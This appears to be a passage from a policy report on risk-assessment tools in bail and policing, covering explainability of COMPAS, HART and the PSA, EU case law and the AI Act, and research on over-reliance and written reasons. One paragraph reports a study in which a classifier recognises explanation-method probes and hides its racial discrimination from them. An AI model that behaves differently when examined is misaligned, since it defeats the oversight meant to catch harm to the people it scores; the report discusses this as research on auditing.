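| What it can't see | Personal circumstances outside its questions | Facts outside the records Durham police supplied |

The company behind COMPAS keeps the tool's weights secret. A judge can see that a defendant's answers include an early first arrest but can't tell whether it moved the score by one decile or four. NAPSA, the American association of pretrial services agencies, quotes researchers who object that the company also won't share COMPAS's scaling or detailed validations. NAPSA recommends transparent, non-profit and locally validated tools.

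HART had a different problem, which was its complexity. It was a random forest, a large collection of decision trees. Each tree asks a series of questions about the person, such as whether they are under a certain age, and ends with a vote for low, moderate or high risk. The rating with the most votes wins. Marion Oswald and colleagues, two of whom had worked on HART, reported in a 2018 paper that the model had 509 trees and more than 4.2 million decision points. An officer could read any one branch but could not work out from the branches why a particular suspect was rated high-risk.

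Yeung and Harkens (2023), in *How do 'technical' design-choices … create constitutional dangers?*, point out two facts about HART that matter more to its users than its decision trees do. Its developers trained it on arrests, but many arrests don't lead to a conviction and many crimes don't lead to an arrest, so it should have been called an arrest predictor. They also considered it worse to rate a dangerous person harmless than to rate a harmless person dangerous, and tuned the model accordingly. An officer who knew only this second fact would have good reason to discount a "high" rating. Yeung and Harkens could not establish whether officers received any explanation with the ratings.

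Software can produce an explanation for a model like this after the fact. In one common method, it makes many slightly altered copies of the suspect's record, runs them through the model and records how the rating changes. It then fits a simple formula to those results and presents the factors with the largest weights as the reasons for the rating. The formula approximates the model's behaviour only for records similar to the suspect's, and even there it may be inaccurate.

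Explanation methods can also be made to mislead. In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues built a classifier that labelled people in the COMPAS data by race alone. They added a component that recognised the artificial records these methods generate and classified those records by an irrelevant fact. The explanations then pointed to the irrelevant fact, while the classifier went on discriminating against real people. A plausible list of reasons therefore doesn't prove that the system used them, even when there is no cause to suspect a police supplier of deception.

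The alternative is to use a model that needs no added explanation. Elaine Angelino, Cynthia Rudin and colleagues found a short set of rules that predicted rearrest in the Broward County data about as accurately as COMPAS. The rules predict rearrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. One advantage of such rules is that judges can easily see their faults. For example, these rules treat every 19-year-old man as a future offender, which few judges would be comfortable doing.

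### How the wording of a risk changes decisions

The same correct probability can have different effects depending on how a report words it. In an experiment published in 2000, Paul Slovic, John Monahan and Donald MacGregor asked clinicians whether to discharge a psychiatric patient. 21% refused when the report gave the risk of violence as a percentage chance, and 41% refused when it gave the same risk as a number of patients "out of every 100", perhaps because the clinicians pictured the violent patients. This is a problem for the common advice to present risks as frequencies, and for the warning about COMPAS drafted in the previous section, which followed that advice.

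It also matters whether the report gives the chance of failure or of success. Nicholas Scurich and Richard John (2011) asked people whether to commit someone to a psychiatric institution. They generally chose to commit the person when told of a "26% probability of violence", but to release the person when told of a "74% probability of no violence". The effect was strongest at moderate levels of risk, where many contested bail decisions lie.

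Fresno County's success rates would therefore probably encourage release more than the equivalent failure rates. Fair Trials might welcome that, since it wants tools to favour release, but it wouldn't mean that officials understood the risk any better. A report could print both numbers, for example that 34 of 100 similar people had a new arrest or charge and 66 did not. That seems the fairest option, though neither experiment tested it on bail judges.

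Verbal labels can mislead officials just as numbers can. Reports often describe a tool's accuracy with adjectives, and two PSA studies that cite the same 2013 source use different ones. The AUC for New Mexico's violence flag was 0.584. Severson and colleagues class a value in that range as "poor", but it would be "fair" on the scale in Sonoma County (2023). A judge in California could therefore read a more favourable description of the same performance than a judge in New Mexico. Severson and colleagues recommend giving decision-makers more information about uncertainty, especially for violent crime.

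### What EU law requires

The CJEU connected understanding with human review in *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19, 2022). The case concerned a directive under which airlines send passenger data to national police units. Software checks the data against databases and preset criteria and flags people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. An official must then review each match individually. This review matters because at least five out of six people the automated checks flagged in 2018 and 2019 were false matches.

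The court upheld the directive but read it narrowly. It held that the directive's requirement of "pre-determined" criteria excludes self-learning systems that can change their criteria or weights without human intervention. It added that such systems might be too opaque for anyone to understand why they had flagged a passenger. The official's review could then become pointless, and the passenger might have no effective way to challenge the result in court.

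The judgment also requires states to give human reviewers clear rules and objective criteria for checking matches, including for discrimination. Where appropriate, authorities must prefer the result of the human review to the automated one.

It is unclear how far the judgment applies beyond airports. Developers train a model like HART once and then freeze it, so it doesn't change its own criteria. The court's reading of "pre-determined" might therefore not exclude it, even if the same wording applied. The court's concern about opacity would exclude it, because an officer can't trace how a random forest reached its result, whether or not the model is frozen. That part of the judgment rests on the right to an effective remedy in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which defence lawyers can invoke wherever EU law applies.

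In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. Under the GDPR, people subject to automated decisions can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The court held that the customer was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn personal data into the result.

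The court said that neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough, because a layperson couldn't follow either. In this report's terms, the court required intelligibility, which it said transparency alone can't provide. It suggested that it might be enough to tell CK to what extent different personal data would have changed the result.

The ruling helps criminal defendants only indirectly. The right belongs to the person scored rather than the official using the score. The Law Enforcement Directive also gives people a right of access to their data, but it omits the GDPR's reference to "the logic involved". Still, it would be odd if a phone customer could demand a comprehensible explanation of a credit score while a judge deciding on someone's liberty had to work without one.

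The AI Act comes closer to giving officials such an account. Under Article 13, providers of high-risk systems must make them transparent enough for deployers "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The instructions for use must cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, and known circumstances that could create risks. Where appropriate, they must also cover its performance for particular groups and any features that help explain its output. This information includes most of what the judge needed in the PSA example.

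The instructions go to the deployer rather than the sergeant. A force could keep a 90-page manual at headquarters and put only a red, amber or green rating on the custody screen. Article 14(4)(c) partly addresses this by requiring providers to enable the system's overseers to interpret its output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools available. A bare colour would probably fail that test. It is less clear whether a list of influential factors would pass, since someone can interpret an output correctly and still be unable to tell whether it is wrong. Article 86 gives some affected people a right to an explanation of the reasons for the final decision.

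### The trade-secret objection

Companies that sell risk tools object that disclosure would let competitors copy products the companies have paid to develop. They could also argue that fewer firms would then invest in better tools, leaving courts with worse ones. This is a real drawback. Fair Trials accepts that innovation needs strong intellectual property laws, but argues that commercial interests can't outweigh the rights of people suspected of crimes.

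Austrian law generally refused access to information where disclosure would endanger a trade secret. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the EU Court of Justice held that EU law does not allow such a blanket rule. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides case by case how much the person may see.

That procedure suits a lawsuit better than a bail hearing, where a judge has a few minutes and can't wait for a regulator. But the judge in the PSA example mostly used information that is hard to justify keeping secret. Without revealing any code, a company can publish what its tool predicts, how often people in each band fail, and what the tool leaves out. Only the weights would help a competitor much. A state that wants its judges to see the weights can refuse to buy a tool that hides them, and the PSA shows that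 it would have an alternative.

### How judges responded to explanations of the PSA

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the EU court suggested what computer scientists call a counterfactual explanation, which describes a small change to the input that would have changed the output. An example is "With one fewer missed hearing, the recommendation would have been release without supervision." Such explanations are attractive because people can follow them without understanding the model.

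Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022), in *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, tried such explanations on eight sitting judges in two American states. All came from districts that used the PSA, and they averaged 16 years on the bench. The researchers built fictional defendants from real Iowa cases and gave each judge the charge, the risk factors, the scores and a recommendation on a scale from A to F. The judge thought aloud and chose release conditions. The researchers then showed the judge every single change to the record that would have moved the recommendation up or down, and asked if they wanted to reconsider.

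At first, the judges took the hypothetical changes for real ones. One looked at a counterfactual with a single missed hearing and thought the defendant now had one missed hearing instead of two. Several asked what the pending charge was, though there was none. In a real hearing, a judge who made this mistake might detain someone over a conviction that existed only in the explanation.

Once the researchers had cleared this up, the judges ignored the counterfactuals. One asked, "If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?" After four interviews, the researchers added a live presentation on what the explanations meant and how to use them. Nearly all of the remaining four judges could then explain a counterfactual correctly, but they still didn't use it to change a decision. This result most undermines the idea that understanding leads to scrutiny.

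The researchers think the cause was legal training rather than poor mathematics. Judges often ask whether an injury would have happened if the defendant had acted differently, but they don't ask what they would do with a defendant with a different past. A counterfactual about the PSA looks like the second question, even though it is about the tool.

The judges' view has some merit, because knowing that one fewer missed hearing would have changed the recommendation doesn't make the recommendation wrong. The explanation would matter if the judge had a reason to disregard the missed hearing, such as the man having been in hospital. One judge saw this possibility and said the counterfactuals could show which facts to ask the lawyers about in court. The same judge would also have worried about the tool if one small change had moved the recommendation several steps.

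The study has limits besides its size. The judges committed to a decision before they saw the explanation, and people don't like to reverse themselves minutes later. They could already see all the PSA's inputs, so the explanations could add less than they would for a secret tool. The researchers also tested only one layout, a crowded one that confused some judges by listing changes in both directions.

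The interviews also showed that officials can misunderstand a score even when its formula is published. One judge, who used the PSA at work, objected to a new-arrest score of 2 for a young man with no record because he had "only got the one charge". The judge seems to have thought the score counted charges, when it forecasts future arrests. The 2 came entirely from the man's age, as the freely available scoring table shows.

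### Explanations that increased agreement with wrong advice

Ignoring an explanation is fairly harmless. In several experiments, explanations made people more willing to follow advice that was wrong.

Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) had people judge the sentiment of reviews and answer law school admission questions with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The AI's advice improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether or not it was correct, apparently in part because reasons make even a wrong answer sound more convincing.

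Easily understood explanations can mislead professionals too. Maia Jacobs and colleagues (2021) asked 220 clinicians to choose antidepressants for hypothetical patients. Correct AI recommendations did not significantly improve their choices, and incorrect ones made their choices worse when they came with a short, easily readable explanation. Short summaries written for judges could have the same effect. Yacoby and colleagues, citing earlier research, note that people may also trust an algorithm more after seeing explanations that don't accurately reflect how it works.

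Even a simple model can make its mistakes harder to notice when people can see how it works. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) asked people to estimate New York flat prices with help from a model. Some saw a clear model with two inputs and their weights, while others saw a black box. Those with the clear model were better at predicting its estimates, but worse at noticing and correcting the mistake when it badly overpriced an unusual flat. The researchers suspect that the extra numbers distracted people from how unusual the flat was, and pointing this out to them helped.

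This raises a concern about the PSA example above, where I gave the judge a table of 24 cells. The table is useful to a judge who already suspects the pending charge, but it may distract one who would otherwise have noticed that the police report describes a different man.

Newer studies of chatbots have found similar results. In a 2025 experiment, Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 308 people answer factual questions with help from a language model. Explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Also in 2025, Jessica Bo and colleagues tested three ways of discouraging blind reliance on a language model, including highlighting uncertain parts of its answer. These reduced over-reliance but generally didn't make people better at deciding when to rely on the model. Neither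 experiment involved judges or risk scores, but police and courts that adopt chatbots should expect fluent explanations to persuade their staff even when the answer is wrong.

### Explanations that helped

Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that explanations reduce over-reliance under some conditions. In five studies, 731 people solved mazes with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. In easy mazes, explanations made no difference, presumably because people could check the answer without them. In hard mazes, an explanation that marked the AI's proposed route reduced over-reliance. Checking whether a marked route hits a wall takes far less effort than solving the maze.

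The helpful explanations differ from the harmful ones mainly in that readers can use them to check the answer. A reader can see whether a marked route goes through a wall or whether a cited source supports the claim. A list of influential words in a review shows why the model reached its answer, but it does little to help someone who doesn't know the right answer judge whether the model found it. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld made this argument in 2023 after reviewing the experiments, and I think it explains most of the results.

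Prior knowledge matters for the same reason. Xinru Wang and Ming Yin (2021) compared explanations in two tasks, predicting whether defendants would reoffend and predicting what kind of trees cover a piece of land. Lay people know something about crime but almost nothing about forest cover. Explanations helped more in the reoffending task, particularly those that showed how much each fact contributed to the prediction. Counterfactual explanations did not seem to help people trust the model more when it was right and less when it was wrong, which fits what happened with the eight judges.

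At a bail hearing, nobody knows whether the defendant will come back to court, so no explanation of a risk score can let the judge verify the prediction itself. But the judge can check whether the recorded facts are true and belong to this defendant, whether the score already includes something the prosecutor has just mentioned, and whether it omits something important. Allegheny County's hotline staff could make similar checks, which probably helped them depart from wrong scores.

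This suggests a narrower version of the Fair Trials proposal. Showing each recorded fact with its source, such as the date and court of a missed hearing, may be more useful than showing the weight of every factor, because the defendant can then say "that wasn't me". The observed failure rate should appear beside the score to correct the judge's idea of what "high" means. The tool could show counterfactuals only when the judge asks how the score would change if a doubtful fact were removed, an option that Yacoby and colleagues also suggest.

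When officials see an AI's output may matter as much as what it contains. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) compared ordinary explanations with designs that forced people to think, for instance by making them decide before they saw the AI's suggestion. The forcing designs reduced over-reliance more than the explanations did, but participants liked them least, and they helped mainly people who enjoy effortful thinking. A court could easily adopt the idea by having the judge note a provisional decision before opening the PSA report, though judges with heavy caseloads would probably dislike it too.

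## Individualised reasons for decisions influenced by AI

The third safeguard Fair Trials proposed is a duty to give individualised reasons whenever an AI output has influenced a decision. The official would have to write reasons based on the facts of the case and state how much weight they gave the output. Courts in many legal systems already have to explain at least some of their decisions, partly so that the losing side can appeal and partly in the hope that having to give reasons will make judges think harder. Fair Trials' proposal depends mainly on this second effect, for which the evidence is mixed.

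### Individualised reasons and individualised assessments

An individualised assessment is a judgment about a person based on their own circumstances. A risk score arguably can't provide one, because everyone with the same recorded facts gets the same score. The PSA, for example, counts a missed hearing the same way whether the defendant overslept or was in hospital.

Individualised reasons explain how the official reached the decision. A judge can write them while using a score built on group data, as long as the reasons explain why the score does or doesn't fit this defendant. Sometimes a judge thinks carefully about the defendant but then signs a standard form, which gives no individualised reasons.

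The word "arguably" is needed because human predictions also rely on beliefs about groups. A judge who expects a man to return to court because he has a job and young children is relying on a belief about people with jobs and young children. However, the judge can consider any fact that comes up at the hearing, while the PSA uses only nine factors. Written reasons should include those other facts.

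### Two decisions to detain

Here are two invented decisions about the same man, Mr B, who is charged with burglary. Both send him to prison until his trial. The first is boilerplate:

> Having regard to the seriousness of the offence, the defendant's record, the risk assessment and all the circumstances of the case, the court finds substantial grounds for believing that the defendant would fail to attend. No lesser measure would be adequate. The defendant is remanded in custody.

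The second is individualised:

> The tool puts Mr B in its highest band for missing court. About half the people in that band here miss a hearing. I give this some weight but would not detain him on that basis. The tool counts two missed hearings, but hospital records show he was an inpatient on the day of one. He has a steady job and two children in the city. But on 12 May, while on bail in another case, he gave notice on his flat and bought a one-way ticket to Oslo in his brother's name. His lawyer proposes daily reporting to the police. He had to report daily in May and stopped after the second day. I therefore remand him in custody.

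The first decision would fit almost any defendant, so there is nothing in it to check. The second contains half a dozen statements that would be false of most people, and Mr B's lawyer can look up nearly all of them. The lawyer also knows what to challenge. If the ticket turns out to have been for the brother, the decision loses its main support, because the judge has written that the score would not have been enough. The lawyer can't tell from the first decision whether the score determined the outcome or played no part in it.

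The statement in the second decision that the judge gave the score "some weight" remains hard to check, because only the judge could know whether it is true, and judges may not know either.

### What human rights law already requires

The European Court of Human Rights has long held that the right to a fair trial under Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights includes a reasoned judgment, although the article doesn't mention reasons. A court need only address the arguments that could decide the case, and an appeal court can sometimes adopt the lower court's reasons. If a convicted person attended the hearings and heard the essential arguments, the European Court may accept that they understand the result even though the judgment contains little explanation.

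The duty is also largely formal. The Strasbourg court asks whether the judgment contains reasons that respond to the case, and generally leaves national courts to decide whether those reasons are correct.

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights does not generally require a judge to mention a risk score. If the defence argues, for example, that the score counted someone else's conviction, the court must respond if this could change the result. But the defence can't make that argument if it doesn't know there was a score, and a judgment that never mentions the score can then satisfy Article 6.

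Article 5, which protects liberty, sets a stricter rule for detention before trial. The Strasbourg court requires judges to give "relevant and sufficient" reasons, and held in *Buzadji v. Moldova* (2016) that this duty applies from the first detention decision after arrest. The court has repeatedly rejected formulaic reasons, so the boilerplate decision about Mr B would probably breach the Convention even if no algorithm had been involved.

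According to Fair Trials, a lack of case-specific reasoning in pre-trial detention decisions is already a serious problem in many EU countries, and AI could make the decisions even more standardised. This supports requiring individualised reasons for decisions influenced by AI. However, judges have had a duty to avoid boilerplate for years and many still write it, so a new duty with much the same content could fail in the same way.

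Some judges, in China and elsewhere, also have an incentive to keep their reasons short. China Justice Observer's *Chinese Judges Learning How to Write Reasons for Judgment* describes judges who do so because a longer text gives the parties and the appeal court more mistakes to find.

### Proposals for a stronger duty

Fair Trials would require officials to state how much weight they gave an AI output in pre-trial detention decisions and in any other decision that significantly affects the defendant's rights.

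Judges don't usually think in percentages, and one who wrote that the score "counted for 30%" would be making up a number. It would be more practical to ask what part the score played:

| What the judge writes | What follows from it |
|---|---|
| "Without the score I would have released him." | The score decided the case, so its accuracy is now the main issue |
| "It tipped a close case." | An error in the score could change the result |
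| "It agreed with a view I had already formed." | The decision should stand even if the score is wrong |
| "I set it aside." | The judge should say what was wrong with it |

Some legal scholars propose that judges who use AI give two extra kinds of reasons. "Pragmatic" reasons describe how the judge used the system. They cover the system's version and known limitations, at what stage and why the judge consulted it, whether it changed the judge's first view of the case, and what the judge did to check it. For generative AI, the judge would also disclose the prompts and mark the passages it generated. "Technical" reasons describe the system itself, such as its design, training data and accuracy, and where necessary explain why the inputs in the case produced the output.

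The proposal requires judges to disclose only what they did with the tool. This is easier to enforce than a duty to disclose their true motives, which lawyers call judicial candour, because a log can record when a judge opened a report.

Some items on these lists are much more useful than others. The most relevant to over-reliance are whether the output changed the judge's mind and what the judge checked. The version number and training data are the same for every defendant in a given month. If judges had to include these details in each decision, they would paste them in as boilerplate. The court could instead publish them once and let judges refer to them.

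### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions based on output from a high-risk AI system. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer, the organisation that used the system and took the decision, must then give a clear and meaningful explanation of the part the system played in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

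This right comes close to what Fair Trials asked for, because it covers decisions that a human makes with AI advice as well as fully automated ones. A defendant could use it to ask how the score contributed to the decision. But the right has several limits in criminal cases.

People have to ask for the explanation, and they get it after the decision. A duty to write reasons at the time might make a sergeant think before detaining somebody, whereas a request that arrives a month later mostly produces an account written to answer the request. Only the affected person has this right, so journalists and researchers can't use it to find out how a court treats risk scores in general.

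The words "taken by the deployer" could also cause problems when one body uses the system and another takes the decision, as with OXREC, which the Dutch probation service used to advise judges. The probation service could argue that it took no decision, and the judge that the court was not the deployer. The defendant would then be left without an explanation, much as OQ would have been in the SCHUFA case. The wording leaves room for this argument, although a court might well reject such a narrow reading.

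Simple points-based scores may fall outside the EU's AI Act altogether, and so outside its Article 86 right to an explanation. EU or national law can also create exceptions to the right, which applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. It is also unclear whether explaining the system's "role" means explaining its logic or only how the official used it. The right covers only high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed its main rules for those systems to December 2027, so defendants probably can't make much use of Article 86 before then.

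### UNESCO's guidelines for courts

UNESCO published the final version of its *Guidelines for the use of AI systems in courts and tribunals* in December 2025. The guidelines offer principles and recommendations intended to keep justice "human-led". They address both judicial institutions and individual judges, according to the CADE Project's *UNESCO issues global guidelines on the use of artificial intelligence in courts*. The law firm OlarteMoure counts 15 principles, including transparency, auditability and human oversight, in its summary *Unesco sets the global standard for AI use in the judiciary*.

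In its 2024 draft, UNESCO was unusually specific about the reasons judges should give. It asked them to state how far an AI system's output had informed their decision, how the system worked and what inputs it had received. It also asked them to mark any text produced by generative AI, for instance with quotation marks.

The guidelines are not binding, so a defendant can't appeal merely because a judge ignored them. They could still influence national rules, many of which require much less. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Appendix C*, for example, summarises Brazil's rules as allowing judges to use AI for support while leaving them responsible for the final decision. A judge can comply with such rules without telling the defendant what the AI contributed.

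### Does having to justify a decision make people check the advice?

The argument that written reasons reduce over-reliance has four steps:

1. The official expects somebody to read the reasons and perhaps object.
2. Because of this, the official looks at the file as well as the score.
3. The file contains something that shows when the score is wrong.
4. Having seen it, the official decides against the score.

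Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock's 1999 review of research on accountability found that having to justify oneself often doesn't improve thinking. People who know what their audience wants to hear tend to say it. Accountability helps most when people learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify it to a well-informed audience that cares how they reached the decision and whose views they don't know.

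An appeal judge who might take either side is fairly close to the kind of audience that makes written reasons useful. But a sergeant who has to write reasons for an inspector known to dislike departures from the tool will probably find it safest to agree with the score, and the safeguard will increase over-reliance. Many bail decisions have no audience at all, because nobody appeals or reads the file again.

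The best-known evidence of over-reliance on automation comes from flight simulations. Skitka's *Automation* describes an experiment in which 80 students tracked a target on a computer while watching several gauges. Half of them had an automated aid that announced problems, and the researchers told these students that the gauges were always right but the aid was sometimes wrong. The aid gave six instructions that the gauges or a map contradicted. On average, students followed 3.92 of them, and nearly a quarter followed all six. The aid also failed to report six other problems. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, compared with 0.18 for students without it.

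In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick then tested whether accountability would help. Students whom they made accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer problems and followed fewer wrong instructions than students who were not held accountable. Accountability for other things, such as response times, did not have the same benefit. This matters for custody suites and busy courts, where officials may be more accountable for clearing cases quickly than for deciding them correctly.

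*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a smaller experiment that supports the same conclusion. In a simulated combat task, 52 students used a decision aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among those who were accountable.

When Mosier, Skitka and colleagues repeated the test with trained pilots in airline-type cockpits, imposing accountability made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. But careful pilots may be the ones who feel accountable, so this doesn't show that a rule would produce the same care. Perhaps the pilots already felt so responsible for the aircraft that imposing accountability could add little. Judges seem more like the pilots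 than the students in this respect.

Later research outside aviation is also mixed. *Check the box!*, an experiment on choosing job applicants with an AI system, found that people checked the system's work more after learning that it could make errors, but not after being reminded that they were responsible for the decision. The paper distinguishes responsibility for a task from accountability, the obligation to explain and justify a decision, which it did not test. A duty to write reasons might therefore work better than the reminder, but it might also have no effect. *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias* found no significant benefit from accountability in moral judgments, and cites meta-analyses in which its effects vary widely with the setting and with who is asking.

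Students in the flight simulation could check the computer's advice against gauges that were always right, but no such check exists for a prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend. Written reasons, like intelligible outputs, should therefore help most to catch wrong inputs and missing facts. They would not have revealed the swapped formulas in OXREC.

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes two failures that most experiments lump together. In weak automation bias, people follow a system without looking at readily available contrary evidence. In strong automation bias, they know about the evidence and follow the system anyway. A duty to write reasons could reduce weak bias by prompting officials to check the case file. It could also embarrass officials with strong bias, who would have to write that they followed the system despite a convincing alibi, for example, but it would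 be easier for them to leave the alibi out of their reasons.

Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla argue in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* that people judge algorithms more harshly than human advisers for their errors, and that accountability draws attention to those errors. If they are right, accountable officials might come to reject scores they ought to follow, which would do serious harm when the score favoured release.

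### Judges who justify a decision they have already reached

The strongest objection to requiring individualised reasons is that people often decide first and find reasons later. If so, a judge could follow the AI's score, look for facts that support it and write an individualised decision that barely mentions the score.

Judges' written reasons may omit factors that influenced their decisions. Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn's *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* reports an experiment in which US federal judges had 55 minutes to decide a real appeal from an international tribunal. The experiment varied a weak precedent and some legally irrelevant facts about the defendant. The irrelevant facts affected the decisions and the precedent had no detectable effect, although law professors had expected the precedent to matter more. The judges' written reasons discussed the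 precedent and legal policy but did not mention the irrelevant facts.

Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2021) found the reverse pattern in China, where judges may not cite earlier decisions as the basis for a judgment. Precedent seems to have significantly influenced the participating judges, who spent more time reading earlier cases than statutes but rarely mentioned precedent in their reasons. In both countries, the judges wrote down what the law allowed them to rely on. *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions* (Liu and Li, 2019) showed that Chinese judges influenced by irrelevant facts could use a range of legal techniques to justify the result.

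These experiments involved no algorithms, but they raise a similar concern about risk scores. Any rule that lets judges consider a score but forbids them to base the decision on it gives them a reason to understate its influence. Wisconsin's requirement that judges name independent grounds for a sentence has this weakness, because a criminal file nearly always contains grounds they can cite.

The first of two replies is that reasons can be useful even if they are insincere. Mr B's lawyer can check the ticket to Oslo whatever the judge's real motive was, and a judge who has no such facts to cite will struggle to write the decision at all. This protects defendants when the file contains nothing against them. It does much less in borderline cases, where a judge could justify either outcome and a score is most likely to matter.

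A better approach is to have judges write their reasons before they decide. In *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?*, Liu (2018) gave Chinese judges a case together with something that made them feel hostile towards the defendant. Judges who had to write their reasons first were significantly less affected by it than those who went straight to the decision. This is the most direct evidence that writing can improve a judge's decision as well as the explanation of it. However, in a further study, making judges spend time deliberating had a similar effect. The benefit may therefore come from slowing down, in which case a court could get much of it without requiring written reasons, though it would then have no record of the judge's reasoning.

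*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports experiments in which Spanish lay people judged the guilt of several defendants with wrong advice from a supposed AI system. The advice harmed participants' judgments more when they saw it before judging for themselves than when they saw it afterwards.

Together, these findings strengthen the case for having judges record a provisional decision, with a few lines of reasons, before they see the score, and then record whether the score changed the decision and why. This would also make it much easier to state how much weight the score carried. If a judge provisionally decides to release a defendant but orders detention after seeing the score, the score has plainly carried a lot of weight, and nobody needs to rely on the judge's memory to establish that. Judges may be able to estimate a score's influence without such a record, since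 participants in Green and Chen's experiment could tell roughly how much a score had influenced them, but a dated note is better evidence.

However, some judges would stick to a bad first impression because they had committed to it in writing, and would ignore a score that should have corrected it. The procedure also fails if the prosecutor reads out the score at the start of the hearing.

Giving reasons may also change how judges balance strict law against fairness in the individual case. *Law, Justice and Reason‐Giving* (Katz and Zamir, 2025) investigates this question. According to Katz's summary in Bar-Ilan University's *Judicial decision making*, judges who write justifications tend to favour formal legal rules over equity. This should help defendants where the formal rule makes detention a last resort. But if the local rules include a grid that converts scores into release conditions,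 judges may find the grid the easiest thing to cite.

### Workload and technical knowledge

Writing full reasons takes time. If a bail court hears 40 people in a day and spends six extra minutes on each, it needs another four hours. Those who bought the tool to speed up the court will object that the safeguard has cancelled the benefit.

The objection that individualised reasons take too much time is weaker than it seems. If a tool saves time only as long as nobody examines its output, the saving comes from the over-reliance that the safeguard is meant to prevent. Still, judges who are given no extra time will probably copy reasons from earlier cases, so it is better to keep the duty short enough for them to fulfil. More elaborate reasons also give the losing side more to appeal about. For most cases, the duty might consist of three sentences stating what part the score played, which fact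 about this person mattered most, and why a less restrictive measure would or wouldn't do.

Length has costs for the reader as well. Defendants faced with pages of technical detail may miss the sentence that decided their case.

Judges may also be unable to explain AI systems because they don't understand them. In the UNESCO survey that OlarteMoure cites, 44% of judicial operators already used AI tools, but only 9% had received training. Even trained judges won't be able to say why a model like HART produced a particular rating, and a judge who copied a software-generated explanation into a judgment could give the defendant a false account backed by the court's authority. It may also be unfair to make judges defend a company's design choices.

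The duty to explain how an AI tool works should fall mostly on its supplier and the court administration, leaving the judge to explain the decision. A report for the United Nations (2025) recommends that judges have the authority and opportunity to consult technologists about which AI systems to adopt, and that courts make key information about those systems public. However, if a judge can't say in ordinary language what a score predicts and roughly how often it is wrong, the judge has no sound basis for giving it any weight. The honest reason to write would then be that the judge set the score aside because they didn't know what it meant.

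### When AI drafts the reasons

A judge can now ask a generative AI chatbot to write the reasons for a decision, a problem that Fair Trials did not discuss in 2020. Lopes (2025), in *Bias in Adjudication and the Promise of AI*, notes that some judges already use such systems to summarise case law and draft judgments. She also quotes an optimistic view that AI could find similar cases and suggest a decision, leaving the judge to "focus on the legal reasoning and justification". Given the experiments above, this looks like a bad division of labour, because the judge would be left to rationalise the machine's decision.

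Problems also arise when the judge decides and AI writes the reasons. In one of Liu's experiments, Chinese judges delegated the writing of reasons, as many judges do to their law clerks, and this reinforced their biases. If the benefit of giving reasons comes from the effort of writing them, a judge who leaves the writing to software should expect to lose that benefit.

The draft may also change the judge's mind. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a study in which people wrote with a chatbot's help, and its suggestions shifted both the opinions in the text and the writers' own. A judge who starts with a fluent draft in favour of detention could end up more convinced by it than the file justifies.

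AI drafting also makes individualised reasons much weaker evidence that a judge has thought about the case. Details such as the hospital record and the ticket to Oslo used to show that somebody had read the file, so boilerplate was a useful warning sign. A language model can now find both details in seconds. It can also write reasons that look individualised for either outcome, leading with the ticket if the judge asks for reasons to detain Mr B, or with his job, his children and the hospital record if the judge asks for reasons to release him.

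Reasons drafted by AI would still be checkable, and checking sometimes works. In October 2025 two American federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, told the chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee that members of their staff had used AI tools in preparing error-filled court orders. Neither case was criminal. Lawyers had noticed the errors, and both judges had withdrawn the orders. But invented quotations are easier to spot than an AI's choice of emphasis in a draft whose facts are all true.

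EU law probably won't force judges to disclose AI drafting. Article 50(4) of the AI Act requires deployers to disclose that text is AI-generated if it is published to inform the public on matters of public interest, which might include judgments. It exempts text that a human has reviewed and for which someone takes editorial responsibility. A judge who reads and signs a draft seems to meet both conditions, though it is unclear whether a quick spelling check would count as review.

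A ban on AI drafting would be simple but hard to enforce, and would rule out harmless help with grammar or translation. A more workable rule would require the judge to write provisional reasons personally before opening either the risk score or a drafting tool. The court could then keep these provisional reasons with the prompts and the first AI draft, as California requires police agencies to keep the first draft of an AI-written report. Comparing the documents would show whether the software had edited the judge's reasons or supplied them.

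## The case for making unfavourable scores easier to overrule

A duty to give reasons can make over-reliance worse if it applies only to officials who disagree with the score. Suppose a custody sergeant can accept a recommendation to detain with one click but has to write a page to reject it. Late in a long shift, the sergeant may well accept the recommendation in a doubtful case just to avoid writing the page. Fair Trials designed its fourth safeguard to remove this pressure when a score counts against the defendant.

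### What makes a score hard to overrule

Officials nearly always have the power to overrule a risk score. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green examined ten documents about contested American risk tools, all of which stressed that officials were free to disagree. How often officials do so depends partly on how burdensome it is for them.

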